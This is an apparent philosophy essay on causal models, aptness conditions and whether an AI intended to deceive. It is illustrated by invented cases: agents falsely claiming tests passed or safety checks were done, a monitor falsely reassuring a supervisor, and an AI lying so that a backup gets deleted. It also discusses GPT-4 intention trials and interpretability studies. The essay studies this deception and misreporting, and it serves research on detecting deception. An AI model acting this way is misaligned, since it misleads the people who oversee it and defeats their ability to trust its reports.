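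He defends this by arguing that the things we leave out of a model usually behaved as expected, which is why we didn't notice them. That is plausible for everyday cases, but less so when an investigator adds a variable because something unusual happened. If X = 1 had been the abnormal value in the lamp example, and X = 0 the normal one, the ordering might well have allowed the red lamp to become a cause.

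Others would get stability by changing the definition of causation instead. Gallow's *How to Trace a Causal Process* develops a theory whose causal claims never have to be withdrawn when we add variables. McDonald finds that few philosophers treat stability as a basic condition, and that most think it should follow from something else.

### What the theorems leave out

Halpern's theorems cover a single sequence of models, each larger than the last, and don't compare two sequences that branch from the same model. An example from Wolfgang Spohn shows how such branching can happen. A switch selects whether a bulb is powered by the battery on its left or the one on its right. Both batteries are in, the switch points right, and the bulb is on. In the simplest model, the left battery is a cause of the light, because we may hold the switch at left. If we add a variable for whether each circuit is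 live, the left battery is no longer a cause, because its circuit was dead.

But the equation also fits a device in which the right battery determines when the bulb lights. With that battery in, the bulb lights if the left battery is in or the switch points right. Without it, the bulb lights only if the left battery is in and the switch points left. If we add variables for these two mechanisms instead, the left battery remains a cause.

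Both enlarged models agree with the original about the batteries, the switch and the bulb. Halpern regards them as models of different devices, which we could tell apart by interfering with the connections. But he also allows that the added variables may correspond to nothing physical and only help the modeller structure the story, in which case there would be no connection to interfere with.

The theorems also don't apply when two models give the same variable different ranges, because a conservative extension adds variables without changing the old ones. Halpern proves that such an extension can't change what would happen if we set the old variables to particular values. It can change verdicts about causes only because the definition of causation also lets us hold the new variables at chosen values. The intention test doesn't hold new variables fixed, so a conservative extension can't change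 its result for a given group of outcomes and a given reference policy.

Changing a variable's range can change the answers to even simple questions about what would have happened. If the major could only have ordered a march or stayed silent, the soldiers would have marched whatever he did, because the sergeant's order was enough. If the major could have ordered something else, they don't march in at least one alternative. So whether the marching depended on his order varies with the range we give his variable, although both models are correct about every case they share.

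Finally, some variables are too closely tied to appear in the same model. In Hall's example, David's report and the agreement between the reports fix what Alice reported by definition, so a model with all three variables would violate independence. We therefore can't combine the model that has Alice's report with the model that has the agreement to see which verdict holds in the larger model. Martha's two variables can't appear together either. We could replace them with a single variable that has the values "silent", "soft" and "loud", but that changes the range, so the theorems again don't apply.

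Halpern and Hitchcock say that their considerations "will not usually suffice to single out one choice of variables", and they expect the same to be true of normality orderings. They think the considerations do provide a basis for defending some models and criticising others. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* proposes justifying choices more modestly, by the limits of the measurements, data and techniques available to the modeller.

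McDonald thinks it is too early to conclude that choosing a model is an art with no exact rules. She expects work on possibility and the nature of events to narrow the choice. Until then, there may be residual underdetermination, where two models satisfy every accepted condition and agree with all the relevant facts but still give different answers.

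## Can apt models of the same act disagree about an intended false belief?

Some disagreements between causal models last only until someone runs the right experiment. Take the coding agent that falsely reported that every test had passed. Let M be 1 if the report claims a clean result and 0 if it admits the failure. Let B be 1 if the engineer believes that every test passed, and let A be 1 if her approval goes through. The agent gets 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise. Two modellers agree that the report determined the belief, so each writes B = M. One of them thinks she approved the change because of what she believed, and adds

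> A = B.

The other thinks that the release system enters her approval automatically whenever the report is clean, whatever she believes, and adds

> A = M.

The agent intended the false belief only if A = B is right. An honest report would have given it a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Suppose the false belief would form even if the agent reported honestly. With A = B, the approval would still go through and the agent's payoff would be 1. With A = M, the honest report would block the approval and the payoff would still be 0, so the belief was a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car in the garage fire. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the model's diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision through the outcome to its payoff. With A = M, no arrow leaves the belief.

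Both equations fit the logs, and both imply that an honest report would have prevented the approval. We can test them by letting the engineer read the clean report and then swapping the file for an honest one before the system processes it, which changes the report but not her belief. If the approval still goes through, A = M is wrong, and if it doesn't, A = B is wrong. A model with a wrong equation is inaccurate and therefore not apt, so the test resolves the disagreement.

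In the three cases below, the modellers have no such experiment left to run. The cases are invented examples, not published results. In each, an AI gets a payoff of 1 if a person acts as the AI wants and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy is honesty.

### Case A: two ranges for one belief

An online service has developed a fault. The supervisor is undecided about whether it is faulty, and she will shut it down only if she believes it is. A monitoring AI has to report either "sound" or "faulty", and it scores 1 if the service keeps running. The AI reports "sound", and the supervisor believes the report.

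Let R be the report, B the supervisor's belief, and K a variable that is 1 if the service keeps running. One modeller gives B three values: "believes sound", "undecided" and "believes faulty". The equations are

> B = "believes sound" if R is "sound", and "believes faulty" if R is "faulty"  
> K = 0 if B is "believes faulty", and 1 otherwise.

The other modeller gives B two values, "believes faulty" and "does not":

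> B = "does not" if R is "sound", and "believes faulty" if R is "faulty"  
> K = 0 if B is "believes faulty", and 1 otherwise.

The false report yields 1 and an honest one yields 0. To test for intention, we work out what honesty would yield if B kept the value that the false report gave it. In the three-value model, we hold B at "believes sound". The service then keeps running and honesty yields 1, so the AI intended the supervisor to believe something false. In the two-value model, we hold B at "does not" and honesty again yields 1. But "does not" applies equally to a supervisor who has been misled and to one who has no opinion, so in this model the AI intended only that she lack a true belief.

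Neither modeller can state the other's answer. In the three-value model, the weaker outcome would be "believes sound or is undecided", which is not a value of B, and the test fixes each variable at a single value. (Similarly, as Halpern and Hitchcock point out, the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation doesn't allow "A or A′" as a cause.) In the two-value model, nothing represents the false belief. Yet the modellers agree about what would happen in every case. The one who prefers three values can accept that keeping the supervisor undecided would also have raised honesty's payoff to 1.

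Both models meet the accepted aptness conditions:

- **Accuracy.** All the equations are correct.
- **Exclusive and exhaustive values.** The supervisor is always in exactly one of the three states, and always either believes the service faulty or doesn't.
- **Independence.** She could distrust any report, and the service could run or stop whatever she believed.

Both models also meet the disputed conditions for aptness. Being undecided is a serious possibility for her, since she was undecided before the report arrived. The values of B describe her state of mind, while the fault itself is part of the background facts, so these values are as intrinsic as beliefs ever are. Each verdict is stable because adding variables by conservative extension can't change the result of the intention test. The test doesn't use a normality ordering, and the two models can share one.

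Halpern and Hitchcock would call the three-value variable a refinement of the two-value one, because each value of the coarser variable corresponds to a set of values of the finer one. They ask when a modeller should replace a variable with a refinement and whether a variable can be too fine-grained, but they don't claim to have complete answers.

The behavioural test for belief hides the difference between the models. An undecided supervisor leaves the service running, as she would if she had seen that it was sound, but would shut it down if she saw a fault, so she counts as believing that it is sound. Starace and colleagues call this kind of belief "acceptance", meaning that the agent acts as though it were certain. They think the approach distinguishes belief, disbelief and ignorance, but it detects ignorance only as a failure to respond to the facts, and the undecided supervisor would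 respond to them. Under this test, not believing the service faulty amounts to believing it sound, so both models imply that the AI intended a false belief.

We could find out her state of mind by giving her a second decision, such as whether to certify that the service was sound. She would sign if convinced and refuse if undecided. But we could not infer from her choice which state the AI was aiming for.

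We might instead let the AI give an evasive reply, "no conclusion yet", which would leave the supervisor undecided and the service running. In both models, evasion and false reassurance each give the AI a utility of 1, so neither model predicts which it will choose. Adding a penalty doesn't distinguish the models either. If the penalty reduces the utility of reassurance by 0.1, both predict evasion, and if it reduces the utility of evasion by 0.1, both predict reassurance.

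The offer can reveal whether the modellers are right about the payoffs. If the AI willingly pays the fee to have the supervisor convinced rather than undecided, something it wants must depend on the difference. For example, a convinced supervisor might stop reading the logs. The two-value model can't represent that dependence, so it is inaccurate, and the facts settle the case.

If the AI won't accept a lower payoff, the modellers still disagree about what it intended when it acted, with no evasive reply available. Using evasion as the reference policy doesn't help, because evasion has a payoff of 1 even with nothing guaranteed, so relative to evasion the AI intended nothing.

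The result of such an offer would be harder to interpret with a language model. In one of Ward and colleagues' trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the behavioural version of the intention test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Offering an evasive reply might also remind a model that honesty is at issue, or prompt it to role-play, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns.

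### Case B: overlapping variables

An AI agent finishes some engineering work but skips the safety checks. It reports that it did them, and the reviewer signs off. She works from a list that includes the checks, and she has an open doubt about the work if there is any item she doesn't believe is complete. She already believes every other item is complete.

Let M be 1 if the AI claims to have done the checks, and S be 1 if the reviewer signs off. We can explain the sign-off in two ways. In the checks model, C is 1 if she believes that the checks were done:

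> C = M  
> S = C.

In the doubts model, D is 1 if she has no open doubts about the work:

> D = M  
> S = D.

In both models, the false report has a utility of 1 and an honest one has a utility of 0. Guaranteeing C = 1 in the checks model, or D = 1 in the doubts model, raises the honest report's utility to 1. So in the checks model the AI intended her to hold a particular false belief, while in the doubts model it intended her to have no open doubts.

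Each model is apt on its own. The equations are accurate because she has no other worries. Each variable is either yes or no, so its values are exclusive and exhaustive. The variables within each model are independent, since she could distrust the report, and she could sign despite a doubt or refuse without one. All the alternatives are serious possibilities. C and D both describe her state of mind, and stability and normality are no more of a problem than in Case A.

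But Independence prevents C and D from appearing together in an ordinary model. The reviewer must believe that the checks were done to have no open doubts, so D = 1 with C = 0 is impossible. Independence likewise excludes a model with separate variables for Martha's saying "hello" and her saying it loudly.

Suppose we merge the two variables into one with three values: "does not believe the checks were done", "believes they were done but has another doubt" and "has no open doubts". These values are exclusive and exhaustive, and the reviewer signs only if the last one holds. The false report brings about that value, so the AI intended it. The merged model therefore gives the same answer as the doubts model, and we still don't know whether an agent that intends the reviewer to have no open doubts also intends the included belief that the checks were done.

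One reason to think so is that Ward and colleagues treat necessary means as intended. On their account, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, operate the machine and resist being switched off before it finishes, because it needs all of these to succeed. A necessary part of an outcome seems no less intended than a necessary means to it.

However, an agent that intends a whole can't always intend every part of it. For example, having no open doubts includes having no doubts about the documentation. The reviewer had no doubts about it to begin with and would have had none whatever the AI reported, so the AI can't have intended that part.

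A more cautious principle is that an agent that intends a whole also intends the parts that its decision affected. This covers the belief about the checks, so under it the AI intended a false belief. The principle is plausible, but it adds to the intention test, and we can't apply it within the doubts model, which has no variables for the parts.

We could build a model that has them. Let E be 1 if the reviewer has no doubts about anything except the checks. C and E are independent, and the equation for the sign-off is

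> S = C and E.

E is 1 whatever the AI reports, so guaranteeing C alone makes an honest report as good as the false one. This agrees with the checks model. A defender of the doubts model could object that "everything except the checks" is an artificial property constructed for this argument. They could also say that C itself has parts. If there were four checks, believing that they were all done includes believing that the fourth was done. No accepted condition specifies how far a modeller should divide such states, or makes a model inapt because another model divides them further.

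*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock 2023) offers a more direct challenge. It allows logically related variables into one model by adding a list of permitted combinations of values, and it adds an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation, so that only the constraints limit its value. In one example, a model contains a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Background conditions set the Celsius value at 35 degrees, and the patient will suffer heatstroke at 40. If we set the Fahrenheit value to 104 and leave the Celsius equation in place, the model has no solution. If we also disconnect the Celsius variable, its value becomes 40 and the patient suffers heatstroke.

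We can treat Case B in the same way. Suppose one model contains both C and D, with S = D and a constraint that excludes D = 1 with C = 0. We guarantee C = 1 while the AI reports honestly, and disconnect D. The constraint allows D to be 0 or 1, so the reviewer may or may not sign. Beckers and colleagues call such an intervention ambiguous, a term they borrow from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines.

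Adding E removes the ambiguity. Suppose the constraint is that D is 1 exactly when C and E are both 1, and E is 1. Then guaranteeing C = 1 makes D = 1, and she signs. If we instead guarantee D = 1 and disconnect C, C must be 1, and she signs again. The AI intended both outcomes, one of which is a false belief.

Anyone who accepts such models as apt and extends the intention test to them can therefore settle Case B, but only by giving up independence as philosophers generally understand it. This makes Case B the most fragile of the three cases.

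The same method settles less in Case A. In a joint model of the supervisor's belief, guaranteeing that she does not believe the service is faulty is ambiguous between "believes sound" and "undecided", but the service keeps running either way. Both "believes sound" and "does not believe it faulty" therefore count as intended, and we still can't say whether the AI intended only the weaker one.

### Case C: two normality orderings

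A technician wants to free space by deleting a backup. An AI that wants the backup gone falsely tells her that a second copy exists. The site's manual contains the same false claim. She reads the AI's message and the manual together, and either alone would have convinced her. She deletes the backup.

Let M be 1 if the AI tells her that a copy exists, G be 1 if the manual contains that claim, and B be 1 if she believes it. All three are 1, and

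> B = M or G.

Two modellers agree that the equation is accurate, that the values are exclusive and exhaustive, and that the contents of the message and the manual are logically independent. They also agree that each could realistically have been different and that no variable represents a strange or artificial property. Neither modeller has overlooked a fact about which source convinced her first, since the case resembles two rocks hitting a window at the same moment, not Suzy's rock reaching the bottle before Billy's.

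The models disagree only about what is normal. Because the manual made the claim, the technician would have believed it whatever the AI told her. So to show that the AI's message was a cause of her belief, we have to imagine a world in which neither the AI nor the manual made the claim. The normality requirement allows us to use that world only if it is at least as normal as the actual one.

One modeller ranks worlds by what manuals should say. Halpern and Hitchcock give a legal example of such a standard. If a seat belt that doesn't meet the legal requirements breaks in an accident, we can call it a cause of the death. If the belt met the requirements but broke under extreme forces, we blame the circumstances of the accident. A manual that is wrong about backups likewise falls short of what it should say.

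The other modeller ranks worlds by how accurate the manuals at this site usually are. Nobody updates them, and only one in fifty is right about backups. About one time in five, the AI makes a false claim. An accurate manual is therefore more unusual than a false message, so this modeller gives the manual 2 points for abnormality and the message 1. The first modeller gives a misleading manual 2 points and a false message 1. The table shows the total for each world, with higher numbers for less normal worlds.

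| Who makes the false claim | Ranked by what manuals should say | Ranked by what manuals here usually say |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 |
| The AI only | 1 | 3 |
| The manual only | 2 | 0 |
| Both (what happened) | 3 | 1 |

If we judge normality by what manuals should say, the world in which neither the manual nor the message contains the claim is more normal than the actual one (0 against 3), so the message is a cause of the belief. If we judge it by what manuals here usually say, that world is less normal than the actual one (2 against 1), so we can't use it, and the message is not a cause. Both verdicts are stable. If the message is not a cause, the extensions that Halpern's theorem covers can't make it one. We could overturn the other verdict only by adding a detail that favoured the manual, as SH and BH favour Suzy, and the case contains no such detail.

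If the AI made false claims less often than the manuals were right, a false message would be more abnormal than a correct manual, and the message would be a cause on both orderings.

The intention test gives the same result under both normality orderings because it doesn't use them. Suppose the AI didn't know what the manual contained. In its own model, B = M. Lying has a utility of 1 and honesty has a utility of 0, but honesty would also have a utility of 1 if the false belief were guaranteed, so the AI intended the false belief. If the AI had known that the manual would convince her anyway, it could not have intended the belief, because it would have considered the belief certain whatever it did.

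The disagreement is therefore about causation. On the traditional definition, the AI deceived the technician if its message was a cause of her belief, and only tried to deceive her if it was not. Ward and colleagues' theorem linking intention to causation still holds, because it concerns the agent's own model, and this AI's model left out the manual. Hal Ashton, who studies definitions of intent for algorithms, proposed that intent should not depend on success, and Ward and colleagues' definition of intention also meets this requirement.

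Research on how people judge causes supports both orderings. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a university department let administrative assistants take pens from its office but forbade professors to do so. Participants were more likely to call taking a pen a cause when a professor did it than when an assistant did, even when the situations were otherwise similar. Other experiments show that what usually happens also influences people's judgments.

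"Usually" is ambiguous. *Two Types of Typicality* (Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, 2011) distinguishes what is statistically normal for a particular agent from what is statistically normal for a population, and a similar distinction applies to manuals. Most manuals at this site may be wrong about backups, while this one was right for years until someone introduced an error last month. By the standard of this manual's own history, an accurate version would have been normal, so the message is again a cause.

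In *Graded Causation and Defaults (2013)*, Halpern and Hitchcock explicitly leave open which considerations should affect causal judgements. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic (2015)* criticises them for using a single ranking for both statistics and norms, and proposes using probabilities for the statistics and representing the norms separately. That would show where the two modellers differ, but any rule for combining probabilities and norms into a single verdict would go beyond the aptness conditions.

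Case C depends on accepting normality orderings, which Blanchard and Schaffer reject. Without a normality ordering, the message is a cause and the disagreement disappears. However, the condition of serious possibilities, which they accept, can bring it back. If an accurate manual was never a serious possibility at this site, G has no value 0, and nothing the AI does in the model affects the belief. Two modellers could easily disagree about whether a chance of one in fifty is serious enough.

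### Is one model in each pair covertly inapt?

In the automatic approval example, the equations A = B and A = M predicted different results for an experiment that someone could run. In Cases A and B, the modellers make the same predictions about the reports, the service and the sign-off, and in Case C they use the same variables and the same equation. They disagree about how finely to divide the alternatives, or about which alternatives are normal enough to count, so more logs would not settle the disagreement.

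A critic might reply that one model in each pair must have broken an aptness condition unnoticed. If only one of McDonald's modal profiles were correct, it might rule out one of the models, as it would in the example of the train and the two tracks. But the modellers here can share a modal profile. In Case A, both accept that the supervisor could have been undecided, although only one gives that possibility its own value. In Case B, both accept that the reviewer could have had other doubts, and in Case C, both accept that the manual could have been accurate.

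McDonald also says that aptness is relative to a purpose, and this gives the critic a stronger argument. Our purpose is to find out whether the AI intended a false belief, and a model that doesn't represent the false belief seems unfit for that, just as a variable with only the values "hard push" and "no hard push" is unfit once we also want to know what set off the alarm. This would exclude the two-value model in Case A and the doubts model in Case B, so the AI would have intended a false belief in both cases.

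But the same reasoning would lead us to attribute too many intentions to the AI. Suppose we divide "believes sound" in Case A into "fairly sure it is sound" and "nearly sure it is sound", and that the AI's report made the supervisor nearly sure. If we ask whether the AI intended her to be nearly sure, then by the critic's argument we should use the finer range, because only that range can represent this degree of confidence. When we hold her belief at "nearly sure", honesty yields 1, so the AI intended her to be nearly sure. That is hard to accept, because her being fairly sure would have served the AI just as well.

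The critic could answer that a range of four values is too fine, since the added distinction doesn't affect whether the service keeps running. But the modeller who prefers two values can say the same about distinguishing being convinced from being undecided. To defend three values against both two and four, the critic needs a rule about how fine a range should be, and none of the accepted conditions provides one.

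The critic has a different argument in Case C. To show that the manual was a cause, we must imagine the same world as we would to show that the message was. If we rank worlds by what manuals here usually say, neither is a cause, and the model contains no cause of the technician's belief. That result is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but it doesn't breach any aptness condition, and a modeller who thinks such beliefs are routine at this site may accept it.

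## Does this disagreement arise with real AI systems?

In Cases A to C the modellers agree on every relevant fact, because the cases stipulate the facts. People who investigate a real system rarely do. They may disagree about what it intended only because nobody has run the right experiment yet, as with the engineer whose approval might have been automatic. To find residual underdetermination in a real dispute, we have to ask whether the two sides would still disagree if they had the missing facts.

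### GPT-4 and the explosive

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version of their intention test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In each trial, they described a situation to GPT-4 and noted its reply, then repeated the description with an added sentence that guaranteed some outcome. If the second reply differed in meaning from the first, they took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the outcome.

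Most of the results are plausible. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, so it had intended the user to get help. In another trial, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana" but continued if the user had said "apple", so it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

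The trial with C-4, mentioned under Case A, is harder to interpret. GPT-4 refused to translate the instructions once the user claimed to know how to make the explosive. By the test, this means it had intended to teach the user. But the sentence containing that claim also named the explosive, and both of Ward and colleagues' interpretations of the result depend on that.

On the first reading, the test relied on a wrong model of what GPT-4 represented. GPT-4 had not connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, just as Louis had not connected the pedestrian with his uncle, so it could not have intended to teach anyone to make C-4. On the second reading, GPT-4 represented the text correctly from the start, but the name changed the balance between the helpfulness and the harmlessness that OpenAI had trained into it. Ward and colleagues think that the teaching may have been intentional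 in that case.

The second reading only weakly supports that conclusion. The intention test guarantees an outcome while keeping the agent's goals fixed. If the added sentence changed GPT-4's goals, its refusal is little evidence of why it originally translated the text. Let E be 1 if the user has an English version and K be 1 if the user knows how to make C-4. If GPT-4's original utility came from E, guaranteeing K = 1 would have left it with just as much reason to translate, and the teaching was a side effect. If the utility came from K, the teaching was intended. If GPT-4's goals changed, both models fit the two replies.

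Two more prompts would help. In one, the user could guarantee the knowledge without naming the explosive, by saying "I already know how to do what this text describes". In the other, the user could name the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 translated in the first case and refused in the second, the name rather than the guarantee would explain the refusal, and the result would not be evidence of an intention to teach.

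Both of Ward and colleagues' readings predict that pattern, so we need other evidence to choose between them. We could put "How to make C-4" at the top of the French text. If GPT-4 translated the heading and then the rest, it would be hard to argue that it had failed to connect the text with the explosive. A refusal would be less informative, because the heading could have revealed what the text was or changed GPT-4's priorities. We would then need evidence from inside the network about whether GPT-4 had identified the explosive when it translated the text without the heading.

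All of these are missing facts. A simpler system shows how such facts can settle a dispute. In the videogame CoinRun, an agent has to collect a coin, which is normally at the far right of the level. An agent that runs to the right might be after the coin or might only want to reach the end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it ignored the coin and ran on. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, by itself, a sufficient reason for what the agent did. Agents that had trained with coins in many different places did change course to collect them. (Ward and colleagues add that checking every group of outcomes, as the full definition requires, is infeasible in practice.)

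### When a label decides whether there is an agent

The intention test assumes that we already know which part of a model is the agent. *Discovering Agents* proposes a way to find out. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

In its main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only three times in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it chooses right and 30 per cent if it chooses left. If we change the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse learns of this, it should start choosing left.

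To represent this, the model has two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables describe the mouse's choice, its position and its payoff. Each of these has a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variables here are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the probability that the cheese is on the right. Changing that probability changes the mouse's rule, so the method classifies the mouse as an agent.

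MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that whether the method in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent depends on how we label the variables. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can tell where the cheese is, moves towards it or away from it, and gets it or doesn't. We could treat the cheese's position as something the mouse observes, or as part of the mechanism that determines which movements lead to cheese. The causal structure is the same either way, but the method finds an agent only if the model labels some variables as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues add that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism.

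*Discovering Agents* itself offers a partial reply. If the mouse is put in the grid repeatedly, an intervention on a mechanism lasts through every round, so the mouse can learn about it, whereas an intervention on an ordinary variable affects only one round, after the mouse has finished learning. On this interpretation the labels correspond to different experiments, and two modellers who label the variables differently might simply mean different interventions. But a story about a single round gives them no basis for choosing between the labels. Their disagreement then resembles Case C, where the models share their variables and equation and differ only in what the modellers have added.

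The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent on this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. *Discovering Agents* likewise concludes that, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy, which no longer changes, generally is not. Ward and colleagues argue that language models are different because they adapt to information in the prompt. Even so, an investigator who finds that a model misleads people must decide whether to look for the intention in the model alone or in the model together with its training.

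MacDermott and colleagues prefer a measure that needs no mechanism labels. It is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues some payoff than by assuming that it acts at random. For a mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction that assumes a payoff has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69.

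This removes one arbitrary choice but leaves others. The score depends heavily on which variables we include, and it may change if we replace a variable that has two values with one that has many. If we score a system by its own actions, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum, because some payoff function will reward exactly what it did. If we leave out the variable a system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as measuring the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. They suggest that reverse engineering a network might show which variables it pursues, though in 2024 they considered that research to be at a very early stage.

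### Do a network's internals fix the variables?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network runs. If each network ran exactly one algorithm, we could take the variables for our causal model from that algorithm. In Case A, for example, we might look inside the monitoring AI to see whether it distinguishes a convinced supervisor from an undecided one.

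Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such explanations are unique, using networks small enough for them to search the candidates exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They searched for circuits, parts of the network that could do the task alone, and then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all.
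- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searched for neurons that could play the part of each algorithm's variables. To test a candidate, they replaced the values of those neurons with the values from a run on a different input, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways of matching neurons to variables that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

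The second result matters more for disputes about intention because the test consists of interventions. In the automatic approval example, one intervention was enough to rule out either A = B or A = M. Here, many incompatible explanations fit the results of every intervention in the test.

As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, so fewer explanations may fit large models that do many things. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to explain why.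 They add that someone who only wants to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation.

In a large network, the information about one variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the neurons' values before looking for variables in them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this transformation can be as complicated as we like, provided it is reversible, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs never lead to the same internal state and that, for each output, every layer has some state that would produce it.

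Their experiments went further than the theorem. One task was to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right answer is Juana. With complicated transformations, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models, whose weights were random. With linear transformations, the simplest kind in common use, they came close to a perfect match only after the models were trained.

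The problem of artificial variables arises here too, because a sufficiently complicated transformation can produce variables inside a network that are as artificial as the one in Hall's example for whether two reports agree. Allowing only linear transformations would exclude many of these variables, but there is growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways. The theorem proves that a matching transformation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

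Linear transformations have problems of their own. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but isn't connected to any later part of the network, so it can't affect the output. But a linear transformation can combine this neuron with whatever part of the network controls the verb. If we then transplant the combined value from a sentence about a man to one about a woman, the verb changes, as if the model chose its verbs by gender. They call such a combination a parasite feature, and they found some in trained models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

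An investigator of deception could make the same mistake. One pattern in a network might distinguish conversations in which the user has a false belief, while another makes the model's reports more reassuring. By combining the two, the investigator could make it look as if the model chose its reports for their effect on the user's beliefs, even if the first pattern never normally influences the second. Further tests could expose this mistake, because it is an error about how the network works and not residual underdetermination. But *Parasite Features* acknowledges that it is hard to define when two parts of a network operate independently.

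Two other studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much it matters that there are multiple explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of words. The circuits looked different depending on whether the words were common or rare. But connections that seemed to be specialised for rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and their method did detect a difference. They conclude that circuits with different wiring can carry out the same computation.

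Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method of analysis instead of the input and got a less reassuring result. The model was GPT-2 small, released in 2019, and the task was again to work out who receives something. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. From each circuit, Mahale derived a statement about which layers produced the behaviour and how widely the computation was spread. These statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next most common to the late ones. The circuits also behaved differently from one another, so they were not just different implementations of the same computation. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, 27.1 per cent of pairs still differed.

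The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept their method fixed. Some of Mahale's settings may be worse than others, in which case part of the disagreement is error. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests that it is easier to determine whether different methods agree than whether any of them has found the truth. On GPT-2 small, different methods often disagree.

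Other work raises doubts about the variables themselves. Sparse autoencoders, a popular technique, break a network's activity down into features that people can often interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the activity can be broken down in more than one way, so the features are underdetermined if we regard them as mechanisms. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing between explanations partly by how much they compress the description of the network. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, because it did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

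There is also a practical obstacle. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most current methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token (a word or part of a word). A misleading report may contain hundreds of tokens.

Looking inside a network could still settle many disputes. If nothing in the network that carries information about the user's beliefs affects what the AI writes, then a causal model in which the AI aims at those beliefs is inaccurate. But looking inside might not settle Case A. Suppose the monitoring AI's network contains a single number that rises as the supervisor becomes more confident that the service is sound. A modeller has to divide that number's range into values before using it in a causal model. One modeller can divide it once, between "believes faulty" and everything else, and another can divide it twice, even though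 both are looking at the same number.

### The shortage of labelled examples

To build a deception detector, researchers need examples of AI behaviour that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we do not have enough such examples. The main reason, as mentioned earlier, is that it is hard to tell what a model believed.

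Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a related criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory. A striking transcript can mislead in the same way. For example, GPT-4's two replies about C-4 fit at least three accounts of what it was doing, as we saw.

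One way to avoid the difficulty is to label what a system did without specifying its purpose. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes cases in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, so that developers can measure similar failures. Two people can agree that an agent altered a record without agreeing about why. "Hid" is harder to use neutrally, because hiding something normally means trying to keep someone from finding it. The blog's broader category, agentic misalignment, explicitly depends on motive, since it covers cases where a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions.

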